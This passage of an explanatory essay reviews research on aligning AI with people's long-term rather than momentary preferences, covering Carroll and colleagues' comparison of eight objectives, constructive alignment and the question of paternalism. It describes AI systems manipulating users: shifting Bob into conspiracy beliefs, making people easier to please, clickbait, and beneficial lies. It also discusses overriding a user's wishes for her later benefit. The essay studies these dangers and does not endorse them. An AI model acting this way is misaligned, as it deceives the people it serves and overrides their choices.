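Only the fall in trust was statistically significant ($p = 0.045$), and the researchers urge caution. They tested five kinds of rating. If none had really changed and the tests were independent, at least one would still give a result this strong about a fifth of the time. Clarity ratings fell in 29 conversations and rose in none, but this change was not significant, presumably because the test compared eight people rather than 71 conversations. More than two-thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework, and two days gave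 people little time to develop regrets. The study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings in daily life, but it provides little evidence about how often people change their minds.

Developers could also try to improve the immediate judgement. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* by Blair, Larson and Law (2025), an AI system asked people to explain their judgements, guessed what they were paying attention to, and suggested other things they might consider. It then predicted how each person would judge new cases. With 30 participants in two studies, its predictions were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than those of a version without the guided reflection. But participants judged the test cases in the same session, so the studies do not show that their answers would have been the same a month later. The system's suggestions may also have shaped the answers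 it then predicted.

### Which version of the person should the system serve?

Better ratings would not settle whose ratings should count. Carroll and colleagues addressed this by giving the person a cognitive state $\theta$ that the AI system can change, as it did when it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They then compared eight objectives that a system might pursue:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
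|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is allowed if the final person approves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system may prevent growth, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help the person develop better values, and may still influence them badly |
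| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Harmful influence can pay off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and serving it may still change the person for the worse |
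| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable option |

ParetoUD starts from unambiguous desirability, which requires every version to do at least as well as if the system did nothing. It then rules out any remaining policy that could be improved for one version without making another worse off.

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective because a person rates an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Only a few minutes separate the "initial" person from the "final" one, but that can be long enough for the answer to affect its own rating. The paper also lists RLHF as a possible example of myopic reward, since it ignores everything after the rating.

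Serving a person's initial wishes can harm them, even though the system gains nothing by changing those wishes. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but fulfilling it would have the side effect of changing his preferences, and he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, even if he rates every later period at −10.

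Periodically asking people again what they want does not reliably solve this. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences. It will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he starts to doubt them, it will try to convince him again. When someone next asks what he wants, he will probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

Changing how far ahead the system plans has mixed effects too. Suppose turning Nora into a keener office worker would first lower her total score by 200 points because of the discomfort, and then raise her weekly score by 1 point. A system that maximises her real-time scores over one year won't change her, since it could gain at most 52 points. A system that plans for five years could gain about 260, so it will. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences.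 In these cases, if the changed person would be even slightly more satisfied on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

A system that plans only one step ahead will show people clickbait, because they click before they are disappointed. A system with a longer planning horizon can take into account that people later stop trusting its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

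Their examples are deliberately simple, and each assumes a system with exact information about what every version of the person would want. This makes the result more troubling, because better measurement alone would not remove the conflict. They are still cautiously optimistic. When the values of friends or children are changing, people usually help them in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of the person should take priority. An AI system might also be acceptable without being provably optimal.

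### What do the newer proposals recommend?

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD gives up too much. Doing nothing always passes its test, so in realistic cases it would often recommend doing nothing. They also consider it unrealistic to stop AI systems from influencing preferences, because any system that people use regularly will do so. In *Constructive Alignment*, they propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them:

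- **Inner coherence:** it should not set the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not look back on the whole course of events with serious regret.
- **Bounded influence:** their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind their preferences should not become less accurate.
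- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

These limits partly cover each other's gaps. For example, a manipulated person may endorse the result, but the limit on influence could still rule out the manipulation.

Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a sketch, and their limit on influence still needs much work. It caps the sum, over all periods, of the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and without it. If Nora learns something in the first week of a year that permanently moves her by 1 point, this uses up 52 points of the allowance, while the same lesson in the last week uses up 1 point. Early education would therefore use up far more of the allowance than late manipulation. Another limit, which they describe as a cap on speed, restricts her distance from the comparison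 path at each date, so it would not distinguish a sudden jump from a slow drift of the same size.

The result also depends on the comparison path. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a tutoring system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. They accept that limiting change is the wrong aim when someone is already heading towards addiction or violence.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current training fails to measure long-term harms. Immediate ratings, they say, reward a system for saving people effort, comforting them and agreeing with them, even if it gradually weakens their skills, relationships or confidence in their own judgement. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise.

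They cite recommender systems as a warning. Companies that had optimised for clicks switched to measures such as whether people were still using the service months later. Continued use doesn't necessarily show long-term value, because a person may keep coming back out of a habit they dislike. If Nora opened an AI companion every night for ten years, the company's retention figure would be excellent, but it wouldn't show whether the companion had replaced her friends.

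Asking about her friendships directly would be better but much harder. Denton and colleagues note that diary studies and surveys that follow people for years are difficult to run on a large scale. Many other things happen to people over those years, so researchers struggle to link an outcome to a particular behaviour of the AI system. Developers may also have finished training the model by the time researchers have an answer.

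Other researchers want to rely less on approval. In "Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose judging a system by results where possible. A business plan, for example, would count as good if it produced a business, whether or not the client enjoyed reading it. The system would pursue competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the law. Kazeev and Phan prefer these standards to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition because each can be checked against something other than the user's opinion.

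This works best when the user has already chosen the goal. It can show whether a practice schedule improved Nora's playing, but not whether she should be a musician. Kazeev and Phan accept that their standards don't settle such choices, and would let the system adapt to people's different values in those cases.

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to aim more directly at human flourishing, which includes health, purpose, character and close relationships. They compare the field to psychology, which concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century and only later began to study what makes people thrive. An AI system could likewise avoid every listed harm without doing anyone much good. They also stress that people should be able to decide what flourishing means for them.

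### Is it paternalistic to serve someone's later self?

All these proposals could lead a system to refuse what a person wants now because it predicts that they will be grateful later. This is paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good, and the obvious objection is that Nora has the right to make her own mistakes. The system may also be wrong about her, because it might know how much people regret two-year contracts on average but very little about why she wants this one.

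Even a correct prediction of Nora's later approval may not justify much. Like Leo, she might be sincerely glad of whichever life she ended up in, so her approval gives the system no reason to prefer one life or to override what she wants today.

A system can also win later approval by persuading people to expect less from life, much as Alice's assistant soothed her worries about health instead of helping her eat well. Simulated hindsight doesn't remove this incentive if the simulation includes the person's lowered expectations, because the system can then still influence the later rating.

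Judging a system by people's results creates a different incentive to deceive, which Kazeev and Phan call the "paternalism loophole". Patients follow a treatment more reliably if they have too much confidence in it, and a runner may train harder if a coach exaggerates her chances. A system that learns from outcomes alone would discover that such lies work. Unlike flattery, they are meant to improve people's results rather than win their approval. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. The system may choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but may not invent anything.

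This rule prevents some of the worst paternalism. If Nora asks for help with a letter accepting the contract, an honest system can warn her that people in her position often regret accepting and then write the letter well, but it can't secretly write a bad one. The system still has a lot of power, because it can choose which true things to mention.

Laukkonen and colleagues put more weight on consent. They distinguish a system that a person has authorised to hold them to their long-term goals from one that imposes those goals. Nora could ask an assistant to remind her about practice, or choose one that only follows instructions. The distinction is useful, but people can withdraw consent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant refuses or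 complies, it overrides something she authorised. Alice could make the assistant's decision easier by setting rules in advance for changing her mind, such as requiring a day's notice.

The companies' published guidelines try to balance these concerns. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. The constitution allows reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or simply agree with them. Since October 2025 it has also discouraged behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the model.

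A model that follows such guidelines has to guess what a person would endorse, often from a few lines of text. Anthropic's document suggests relying on what the person has said about their aims. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but the answer should be different if they have said they want to improve. Likewise, Claude should write Nora's letter if she only wants it finished, and help her write it herself if she has said she wants to learn.
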